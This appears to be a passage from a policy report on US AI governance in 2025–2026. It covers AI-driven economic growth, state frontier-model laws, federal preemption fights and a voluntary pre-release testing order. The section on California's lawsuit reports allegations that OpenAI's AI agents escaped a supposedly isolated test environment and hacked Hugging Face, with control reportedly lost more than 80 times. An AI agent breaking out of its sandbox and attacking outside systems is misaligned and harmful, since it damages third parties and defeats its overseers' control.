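The gains are also very unequal. The top 20% of households by income hold 72% of the country's wealth, and the bottom 60% hold 15%. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, the economist Baker (2026) calculates that total wages rose only 0.6% after inflation over the past year, while consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter. He suspects richer households are spending their stock gains.

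Falling share prices would therefore hurt growth even if companies kept building. In Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), Chinn estimated that if real household wealth stayed flat in 2026, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would have been enough to cause that.

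### Jobs, local taxes and power bills

The other effects matter a great deal to the towns that host data centers, but the evidence on them is much weaker.

Building a data center takes many electricians, pipefitters and laborers for a year or two, while running it takes far fewer people. Announcements often fail to distinguish construction jobs from permanent ones, as with the conflicting job figures for Stargate in January 2025. The government counts construction workers and publishes monthly spending on data center construction, but it publishes no count of the permanent jobs that AI data centers create. Some of the construction jobs also take workers away from other projects. Baker cites widespread reports that businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and he thinks deportations have made the shortage worse.

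AI may also be eliminating jobs elsewhere. Citing figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, Knightley reported that employers had attributed 112,713 announced job cuts, 24% of the total, to AI. Those figures depend on the reasons employers choose to give, and investors may like hearing that a company has replaced staff with AI. Soto and colleagues found that the effects on employment had not yet spread through the wider labor market.

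A data center can bring a small county a lot of tax revenue, since it adds billions of dollars of property to the tax rolls without adding students to the schools. But many states exempt servers from sales tax, and some local governments give developers further discounts, so a data center's size is a poor guide to how much tax the public collects. County budgets record the revenue, but national GDP figures don't show how much a town gained or gave up in tax breaks.

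Data centers can lower or raise electricity prices. A data center that pays for its own power lines and buys electricity around the clock can spread a utility's fixed costs over more sales, which lowers everyone's rates. If the utility builds new plants and charges all its customers for them, household bills go up. Official statistics record average prices accurately, but they do not separate the effect of data centers from that of fuel costs, storms and aging equipment. Even so, many voters blamed data centers for their power bills in 2026.

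### A president's incentives

A president who approved a strict limit would see the costs almost immediately. Share prices would react the same day, companies would revise their spending plans at their next quarterly reports, and BEA would publish the first growth figures about a month after the quarter ended. If a compute cap took effect on January 1, 2028, voters would read about first-quarter growth in late April, six months before they chose Trump's successor.

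If the cap stopped AI investment from growing and held household wealth flat, growth would fall by about 1.4 percentage points, based on the Fed economists' figure for early 2026 and Chinn's estimate for wealth. That would have reduced growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 2.2% to 0.8%. The loss could be greater if companies cut their spending outright or investors panicked. The direct loss would be much smaller in a quarter like the third of 2026, when AI imports canceled out most of the investment.

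The harm to growth would also depend on the type of limit. A cap on chips would fall partly on foreign manufacturers, because much of the money spent on chips goes abroad. A ban on building data centers would put American construction workers out of work. Requiring companies to publish test results would hardly affect investment, so a president would have little reason to oppose a transparency law to protect growth.

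The benefit of a strict limit is much harder to see, because if no disaster happened, nobody could tell whether the limit had prevented one or the danger had never existed. Some of the benefit would also come after Trump left office. If the limit reduced a risk spread evenly over the ten years from January 2027, that share would be four-fifths.

Trump's behavior fits this account. On October 29, 2026, the day BEA published its first estimate for the third quarter, he told reporters that "the country is doing unbelievably well" (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). His trade policy is stronger evidence, because he dislikes trade deficits but was willing to accept a larger one to keep data center construction going. Trump has imposed broad tariffs, but Axios reports that his administration largely shielded imported AI equipment from them, even though AI-related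 products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Baker attributes most of the near-record trade deficit in the third quarter of 2026 to chips and related products.

Still, the growth may not earn Trump much political credit. Five days after he praised the economy, voters gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. Inflation was high and wages had barely risen, so many people had little reason to feel that the economy was growing. A president may worry more about a crash than about getting credit for growth, especially since AI shares fell after the midterms.

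### Objections to the growth argument

Critics of the growth argument can say that the money spent on AI might otherwise have gone into something else. In the fourth quarter of 2025, investment in computer and communications equipment rose 61% while other equipment investment fell 17%, according to the Pantheon note that Fortune quotes. Knightley found that business investment outside computers and software fell year on year for six quarters in a row. An adviser at the Minneapolis Fed noted that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. If AI investment were simply adding to other investment, that share should have risen.

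Part of this has other explanations. Chip factory construction fell as money from Biden's CHIPS Act ran out. Rainey says data centers squeezed out home building, but Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames high mortgage rates for the 3.3% fall in housing investment. Both may be right, since heavy borrowing for data centers can push up interest rates. Baker reports that many economists think AI spending caused most of the past year's one-point rise in long-term rates, though he has doubts.

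The objection is more persuasive about the long run than about the next few quarters. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) found that the growth in capital and research spending by publicly traded firms in 2025 came entirely from the largest companies with a positive view of AI. If a law stopped Microsoft from building data centers, the company might return the money to shareholders instead of investing it elsewhere, and cheaper credit and idle electricians could take a year or more to produce new homes and factories. The Federal Reserve could speed this up by lowering interest rates, but with inflation at 3.8% in October 2026, it was considering raising them. Lower AI spending would ease some of the pressure on prices.

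A boom can also end without government action. Baker thinks AI is a bubble whose collapse would hurt the whole economy, and Apollo's *Tail Risks Rising* warns that a recession will become more likely if AI disappoints investors. On this view, a limit might bring forward a loss that was coming anyway, and make it smaller by stopping companies from overbuilding. Even if that is true, it might not persuade a president, because he would be blamed for a downturn he caused in 2027, while his successor might be blamed for one the market caused in 2029. After a bust, however, a limit would reduce growth much less, because companies would already have stopped building.

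The growth argument also leaves out what a serious AI accident would cost. Suppose a limit would reduce output by 1% for one year, and an accident would reduce it by 5%. Counting only lost output, the limit is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 20 percentage points. If an accident would reduce output by 20%, the limit only has to lower the chance by more than 5 points. Counting deaths and other harms would lower the threshold further. But nobody can measure the reduction in risk nearly as precisely as GDP, so a president can accept this reasoning in principle and still decide that the limit is not worth its cost. An accident would change that calculation, because voters and investors would see the harm from leaving AI unrestricted.

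## State AI laws and the attempts to override them, May 2025 to November 2026

State lawmakers have less reason than a president to worry about national growth. In July 2025, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and almost 1,000 more proposals were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The administration and its allies in Congress tried to override such laws through a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order and a proposed national statute. By the end of November 2026, none of these attempts had legally displaced a state AI law, although Colorado had weakened its main one while the federal government was challenging it in court.

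### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI rules, old and new, with no federal rules to replace them.

Republicans chose the budget bill because reconciliation avoids the Senate's 60-vote threshold, but the Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got around this by tying the provision to federal funding, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. A state would have to pause its AI rules to qualify for extra money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays to extend internet service. Reason puts the extra money at $500 million.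 The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted the change.

The moratorium split Republicans. Trump's advisers Sacks and Kratsios supported it, and it was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy.

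Some Republicans objected on principle to the federal government overruling the states, while others wanted to protect particular state laws. The Markup (2025) reported that dissenters feared job losses and the spread of deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people. Senator Marsha Blackburn argued that the moratorium would undermine state laws on consumer privacy and children's online safety. Her own state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz's rewrite created a new objection, because some Republicans did not want to put popular internet grants at risk.

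Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, but she then backed out. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after his deal collapsed, and senators had little to gain by defending a clause that was certain to lose. The whole bill passed only 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie. It would have failed if Republican leaders had lost one more senator over AI, so a few determined dissenters were enough to defeat the moratorium.

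### What California and New York require

With the moratorium gone, California and New York enacted laws on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

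SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must explain how they test for and respond to such risks, and how they secure their model weights. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
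|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that train with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
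| Main provision dropped | Yearly outside audits from 2030 | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

Neither law limits how much computation a developer can use to train a model. The 10^26 figure only determines who has to comply, and a developer that uses ten times as much has the same duties. A company can publish an alarming test result and still release the model, as long as its own plan allows it.

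Legislators in both states had passed stricter bills. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down before they started training it, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 the next year, relying on transparency instead. He later gave up that bill's audit requirement too.

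New York's legislature passed its own release ban in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million. The ban was a strict development limit because it would have stopped some releases. Governor Hochul signed the act only after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the text close to California's. Democratic governors blocked both release bans. Trump's order against state AI laws came shortly before Hochul signed and may have added to the pressure on her, but he had no formal power over either governor's decision.

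### The argument against fifty rules

The industry's main complaint is that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty different sets of rules. Trump adopted this complaint in his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which describes a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is especially hard on start-ups. He also objected that some states regulate beyond their borders.

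The complaint that state laws burden start-ups is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from most of the requirements. The two laws are also so similar that one safety plan could probably satisfy both. The complaint is stronger against the hundreds of other bills, on subjects from hiring to chatbots, since a small company may have to hire lawyers just to find out which ones apply. And if two states' rules contradict each other, a company cannot comply with both by following the stricter one.

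The point about borders is harder to answer, because a developer is unlikely to train one model for California and another for Texas. California's legislature can therefore in effect set rules for people who did not elect it. Supporters of the state laws can reply that Congress could have replaced those laws with a national standard at any time but has not.

Investors and companies funded political groups to advance this argument. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It aimed to elect candidates of either party who wanted a single national framework. In November it chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores was the state legislator who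 had sponsored the RAISE Act, and he was running for Congress in Manhattan. An allied group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national framework, and Meta funded its own committees for state races.

Their opponents started later and with less money. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, gave Public First's political arm $20 million. The industry was divided over state safety laws. The sums were large for a subject that had played little part in earlier elections, and legislators considering an AI bill now had to expect attack ads, whether or not the ads would work. Both sides went on to spend heavily in the midterms.

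### The defense bill and the December order

Republican leaders tried preemption again in the fall of 2025, and by November 19 they were circulating new language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes almost every year and members are reluctant to vote down. Trump backed the idea in the post that called AI investment a "Growth Engine". But the defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and the Republicans who had opposed the moratorium still objected. In early December Scalise conceded that preemption would not be in the bill, and Trump signed the bill without it.

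By then Trump had turned to the powers he already had. On December 11 he signed the order on state AI laws, which gives these instructions:

| Who | What Trump told them to do | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | Created January 9, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state laws | Due March 11, 2026 |
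| Commerce Department | Deny states on the list their leftover BEAD money, as far as the law allows | States were still waiting for guidance on the money in late September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws on AI output | Draft issued for comment July 1 |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones | To begin within 90 days of the Commerce list |
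| White House advisers | Draft a national statute | Framework released March 20 |

None of these instructions cancels a state law, because an executive order cannot do that by itself. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote four days later that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers his objections to each later step. Trump partly concedes this in the order, which he presents as a stopgap until Congress creates a national standard.

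Much of the order depends on the Commerce Department's list. A state loses its BEAD money only if Commerce names one of its laws, and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline starts only when the list is published. Broadband Breakfast's review of the main federal moves, published at the end of November 2026, does not mention a list.

### What the lawsuits have achieved

To defeat a state law in court, the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or existing federal law forbids it. The order suggests several grounds, some more promising than others against laws such as SB 53.

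One argument against state AI laws is that they interfere with interstate commerce. This argument is difficult because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Another argument is that state laws conflict with existing federal rules, but few federal rules cover frontier models, partly because Trump revoked Biden's.

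A free speech challenge is a more serious threat. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. California could answer that test results and incident reports are factual, while the social media law required companies to describe their views on contested subjects.

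The federal government's first case was about discrimination, not frontier models or catastrophes. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a mortgage. It brought six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department joined two weeks later, objecting to the law's exception for algorithms designed to increase diversity. It was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

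No judge ruled on whether the Colorado law was valid. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that all sides asked the court to suspend the case because legislators might rewrite the law, and that a magistrate judge temporarily protected companies from penalties. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

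The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning in court. The lawsuit may not be the only reason, since Governor Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law in 2024, and the state had already postponed its start date. Still, state officials who doubt their own law have less reason to keep it if doing so means years of litigation against the federal government.

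Minnesota banned AI tools that turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nudes, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the refusal mainly to xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. Frank did not discuss whether xAI's constitutional challenge was likely to succeed, and the company appealed the same day.

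The Minnesota case may also have reduced Republican support for the administration. In the December order, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state child safety laws, but he did not place the same limit on the task force. Federal lawyers then sided with a company against a law on sexual deepfakes, the kind of protection that Republican dissenters had wanted to preserve in 2025. Frank said Minnesota had enacted the law "democratically and nearly unanimously" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*).

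The FTC has tried another legal theory. It argues that a state that makes a company alter a model's truthful output is requiring a deceptive business practice, which federal law bans. The commission applied this theory to laws like Colorado's original act in its draft statement. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if a court accepted the theory, it would not affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not regulate the content of a model's output.

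### Money as leverage

A funding condition leaves a state law in force, but the state loses federal money if it keeps the law. The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions to grants if the conditions are clear, related to the program's purpose, and not so costly to refuse that the state has no real choice.

The leftover BEAD money is a much larger incentive than the one Cruz offered. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) put it at about $20 billion, forty times his $500 million. Each of the 50 states would get $400 million if it were shared equally.

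The legal case for withholding the broadband money is doubtful. Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* raises the question of whether a rule about AI is related closely enough to a program for laying cable. Trump seems to have anticipated this objection, because he told the Commerce Department to explain how conflicting AI laws threaten broadband. Judges have been skeptical of similar conditions on other grants. Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement* reports that a federal judge in Rhode Island permanently barred the administration from making public safety grants depend on help with immigration enforcement.

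Delay can put pressure on states even if the condition would fail in court. The head of the agency that runs BEAD promised guidance on the money "this summer", but states were still waiting for it on September 30 (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). Until the guidance appears, states can't spend the money or challenge the condition.

California's response to a related dispute suggests how a state might resist. In November it accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD funding but told Commerce that the grant terms were vague and did not override state law. Advocacy groups had urged it to refuse the money. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration was unmoved, so the disagreement may go to court.

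### From a moratorium to a national standard

In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Congress has not enacted it. Trump had told the framework's drafters not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms, so the proposal was not aimed at state and local bans on data centers.

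Members of Congress then began to offer federal rules in exchange for preemption. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July they introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing risk, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), whose summary mentions no license or training cap.

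As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. For example, if Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under floor preemption but would lose it if federal law were a ceiling.

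*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. The new Democratic House will take up whether to override state AI laws in January. The proposed terms had become much more favorable to the states than those of the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal safety rules.

### Liability and the case against OpenAI

States can also act against AI companies under general laws that long predate frontier models. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into the platform while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. According to the complaint, as summarized in *California sues OpenAI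 over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) by China's state news agency, Xinhua, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days.

Bonta needed no new AI statute or federal consent to sue OpenAI. He accuses the company of unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public, and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

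OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesman said the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers would bring the maximum to $5 billion. He also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

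The court orders he seeks could affect development more directly. A judge who found a public nuisance could order OpenAI to stop the practices that caused it, for instance by forbidding tests of certain agents until the company can reliably isolate them. Such a ban would come close to a strict development limit for one company. But the judge might order only better monitoring and honest disclosure.

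Liability is slow, and it usually comes after the harm. California cities and counties sued makers of lead paint in 2000, partly under nuisance law, and settled for $305 million in 2019. Liability also deters the worst accidents least, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer worth $500 billion faces the same maximum loss from a $1 trillion disaster as from a $10 trillion one.

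But the administration cannot easily block liability. The president cannot stop a state attorney general from suing, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that apply to businesses in general. The White House's request to protect developers from liability for other people's misuse would be little help to OpenAI here, since the agents were its own.

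## 2026: what the administration accepted or imposed in the name of security

While Justice Department lawyers were challenging state AI laws, other federal officials were seeking access to frontier models before their public release. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary pre-release reviews and stated that it did not authorize licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreigner could use its two newest models, and the company switched them off worldwide. The restriction lasted almost three weeks and was very close to the strict limit that the administration had refused to adopt as a general rule.

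### Mythos and the first plans for testing

Officials became more interested in testing after Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let hackers in. Anthropic at first withheld it from the public and let a limited group of organizations use it to look for flaws, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber heightened the concern, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Foreign spies can also use such a model to find flaws, and officials could understand that danger without accepting any theory about machines escaping human control.

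By early May, the administration was considering a plan to require the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local agencies deployed them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that some officials had a broader scheme in mind, which they publicly compared to an "FDA for AI". The FDA decides whether a drug may go on sale, so the comparison implied licensing.

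The Commerce Department announced a much milder measure on May 5. Several developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, but CAISI gained no power to hold a model back. The White House then drafted an order that would have extended this arrangement, which Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, think it would have done largely by adding a way to coordinate it.

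Under the draft, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other outside organizations received it. The draft did not settle what would happen if the testers found the model dangerous. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, the day before the planned signing, that the White House would postpone that decision.

### The canceled signing

On May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already on planes, it canceled the event. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China.

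Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser, called the president that morning and "derailed" the order. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which printed the leaked draft, dates the call to Wednesday night. It also mentions another explanation, that the top chief executives could not attend. Lennett adds Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to the list of people who lobbied against the draft. All these accounts mention Sacks, so his call probably mattered, but Trump may have needed little persuading. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Trump was not keen on the draft either.

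Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating with the government, that any federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary review might later become mandatory. His first point weakens his second, because formalizing what companies already do should not delay them much. His third point resembles the complaint Trump's advisers had made about Biden's reporting duty. No wording can fully answer it, because it concerns what future officials will do. The draft failed even though it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

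The dispute divided Trump's own supporters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other conservatives had written to the president asking for mandatory tests of advanced models, which went further than the draft order.

On May 26, Frazier and Rozenshtein called the draft about as modest as a federal intervention in frontier AI could be. They warned that without an agreed process, the White House would improvise under pressure when the first serious threat came. Trump signed a revised order a week later, but its review process did not yet exist when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic.

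### Draft and final text

Most of the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), matches the leaked draft almost word for word:

| Clause | May draft | Order signed June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST |
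| Which models count | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after classified tests of cyber capabilities | Same |
| Trusted partners | The developer works with the government to choose them | Same |
| Licensing | Nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" | Same |
| Software flaws | The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse within 30 days | Same |
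| Crime | The attorney general prioritizes cases of hacking with AI | Same |

Axios reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, had pushed for the licensing disclaimer. If so, they got it before the canceled signing, since the May draft already contained it. The length of the review is what changed in the last two weeks. Some companies had wanted only 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vance, thought that Sacks had won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". This seems right about the text, though Axios also reports that Sacks kept the scheme voluntary when others in the negotiations wanted it mandatory.

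The shorter window affects testers as well as developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. If the government had reviewed each one for 90 days, it would have had about six under review at any time, compared with about two if each review had taken 30 days.

The new wording on Commerce had less effect. NIST, which houses CAISI, is part of the department, so Secretary Howard Lutnick already oversaw its director. The order formally adds him to the officials whom the lead agencies consult, but the lead agencies are still the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security.

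The order's licensing disclaimer covers only what "this section" authorizes. Defense One describes it as forbidding agencies to impose licensing, but an agency that can require a license under some other law keeps that power. Another clause expressly preserves any authority that an agency already has by law, and Lutnick used such an authority ten days later.

### How the review works

A developer that takes part goes through these steps:

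1. It asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of how well the model can do things like breaking into computer systems.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model next.
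5. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it wants to.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. If a developer plans to supply its partners on October 1, the government's access can begin on September 1, and general release will come later than October 1.

The tests cover only cyber capabilities. The order gives the NSA no basis for covering a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. Biden's reporting requirement depended mainly on the amount of computation in a training run. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that a developer can predict that amount before training, but can also evade the threshold by keeping a run just under it or improving the model afterward. Testing the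 finished model avoids this problem, but developers do not know in advance whether the NSA will cover their model.

The clearinghouse deals with flaws in other people's software. If three AI companies scanned the same widely used program and all found the same 50 flaws, its maintainers would have to sort through 150 reports. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. Industry participation is voluntary, and the work doesn't restrict any AI developer. It could also make powerful models less dangerous to release.

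Agencies had until August 1 to design the full framework for reviews. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline but that the White House would not disclose the contents. Fortune (2026) reports that officials went over the framework on August 4 with selected companies, which agreed to the arrangement. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the White House does not appear to have published it since.

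Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models (which people can use but not download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Models under review must stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Training is largely over by then, so this review can delay a release but does little to slow training.

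The exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download, is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer can withdraw a closed model if someone misuses it but cannot recall an open one after people have copied it. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, a prominent advocate of open models, met Trump and Lutnick the week before the August meeting, but this does not show that he influenced the framework. A simpler explanation for the exclusion is that open developers have less to gain from early access for trusted partners, because everyone gets their models at the same time.

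### Arguments over a voluntary, secret scheme

One argument for voluntary review is that Trump could set it up in two months, whereas licensing needed authorization that Congress had not given. BGR calls the voluntary scheme "a workable starting point". Government testers may also know things about foreign hackers that a company does not, and early access lets defenders fix flaws before attackers get the same tool.

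Frazier and Rozenshtein supported even the 90-day version because they thought the cyber threat was serious enough to outweigh its drawbacks. They conceded that a company that took part would release its model later than a rival that stayed out, that officials who helped choose the trusted partners could favor some firms over others, and that the voluntary scheme could become mandatory.

Critics objected to the signed order for opposite reasons. According to Lennett, Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction". Sanders was right that the order is voluntary as written, since any developer can decline. Thierer was concerned about what officials might do to a company that declined, and the events of June gave that concern some support. A spokesman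 for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which welcomed the order, told NOTUS for *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* that it was "an immense shift" from the previous year, when the White House had rejected AI safety as a concern.

Secrecy was as divisive as voluntary participation. There are good reasons to classify the tests, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities, and an adversary could learn what the NSA worries about. But De Mooy argues that officials could keep the tests secret and still publish the threshold. Export rules on encryption have long worked this way. They state the key lengths that make a product subject to control, so companies know which products are covered, while the government's methods of assessment stay classified.

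De Mooy also wants a fixed time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. Developers could appeal, and the government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed and the results. These changes would make the review more predictable without making it compulsory.

The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on the basis of "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". According to Gizmodo, the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models, which reduced the evidence available. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviews have found anything serious, or whether any developer has changed a model because of one.

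Smaller companies also have a commercial complaint. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework, which had been seen mostly by large companies. A start-up that has not read the rules cannot prepare for the review. The disadvantage is limited for now because many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework.

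### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

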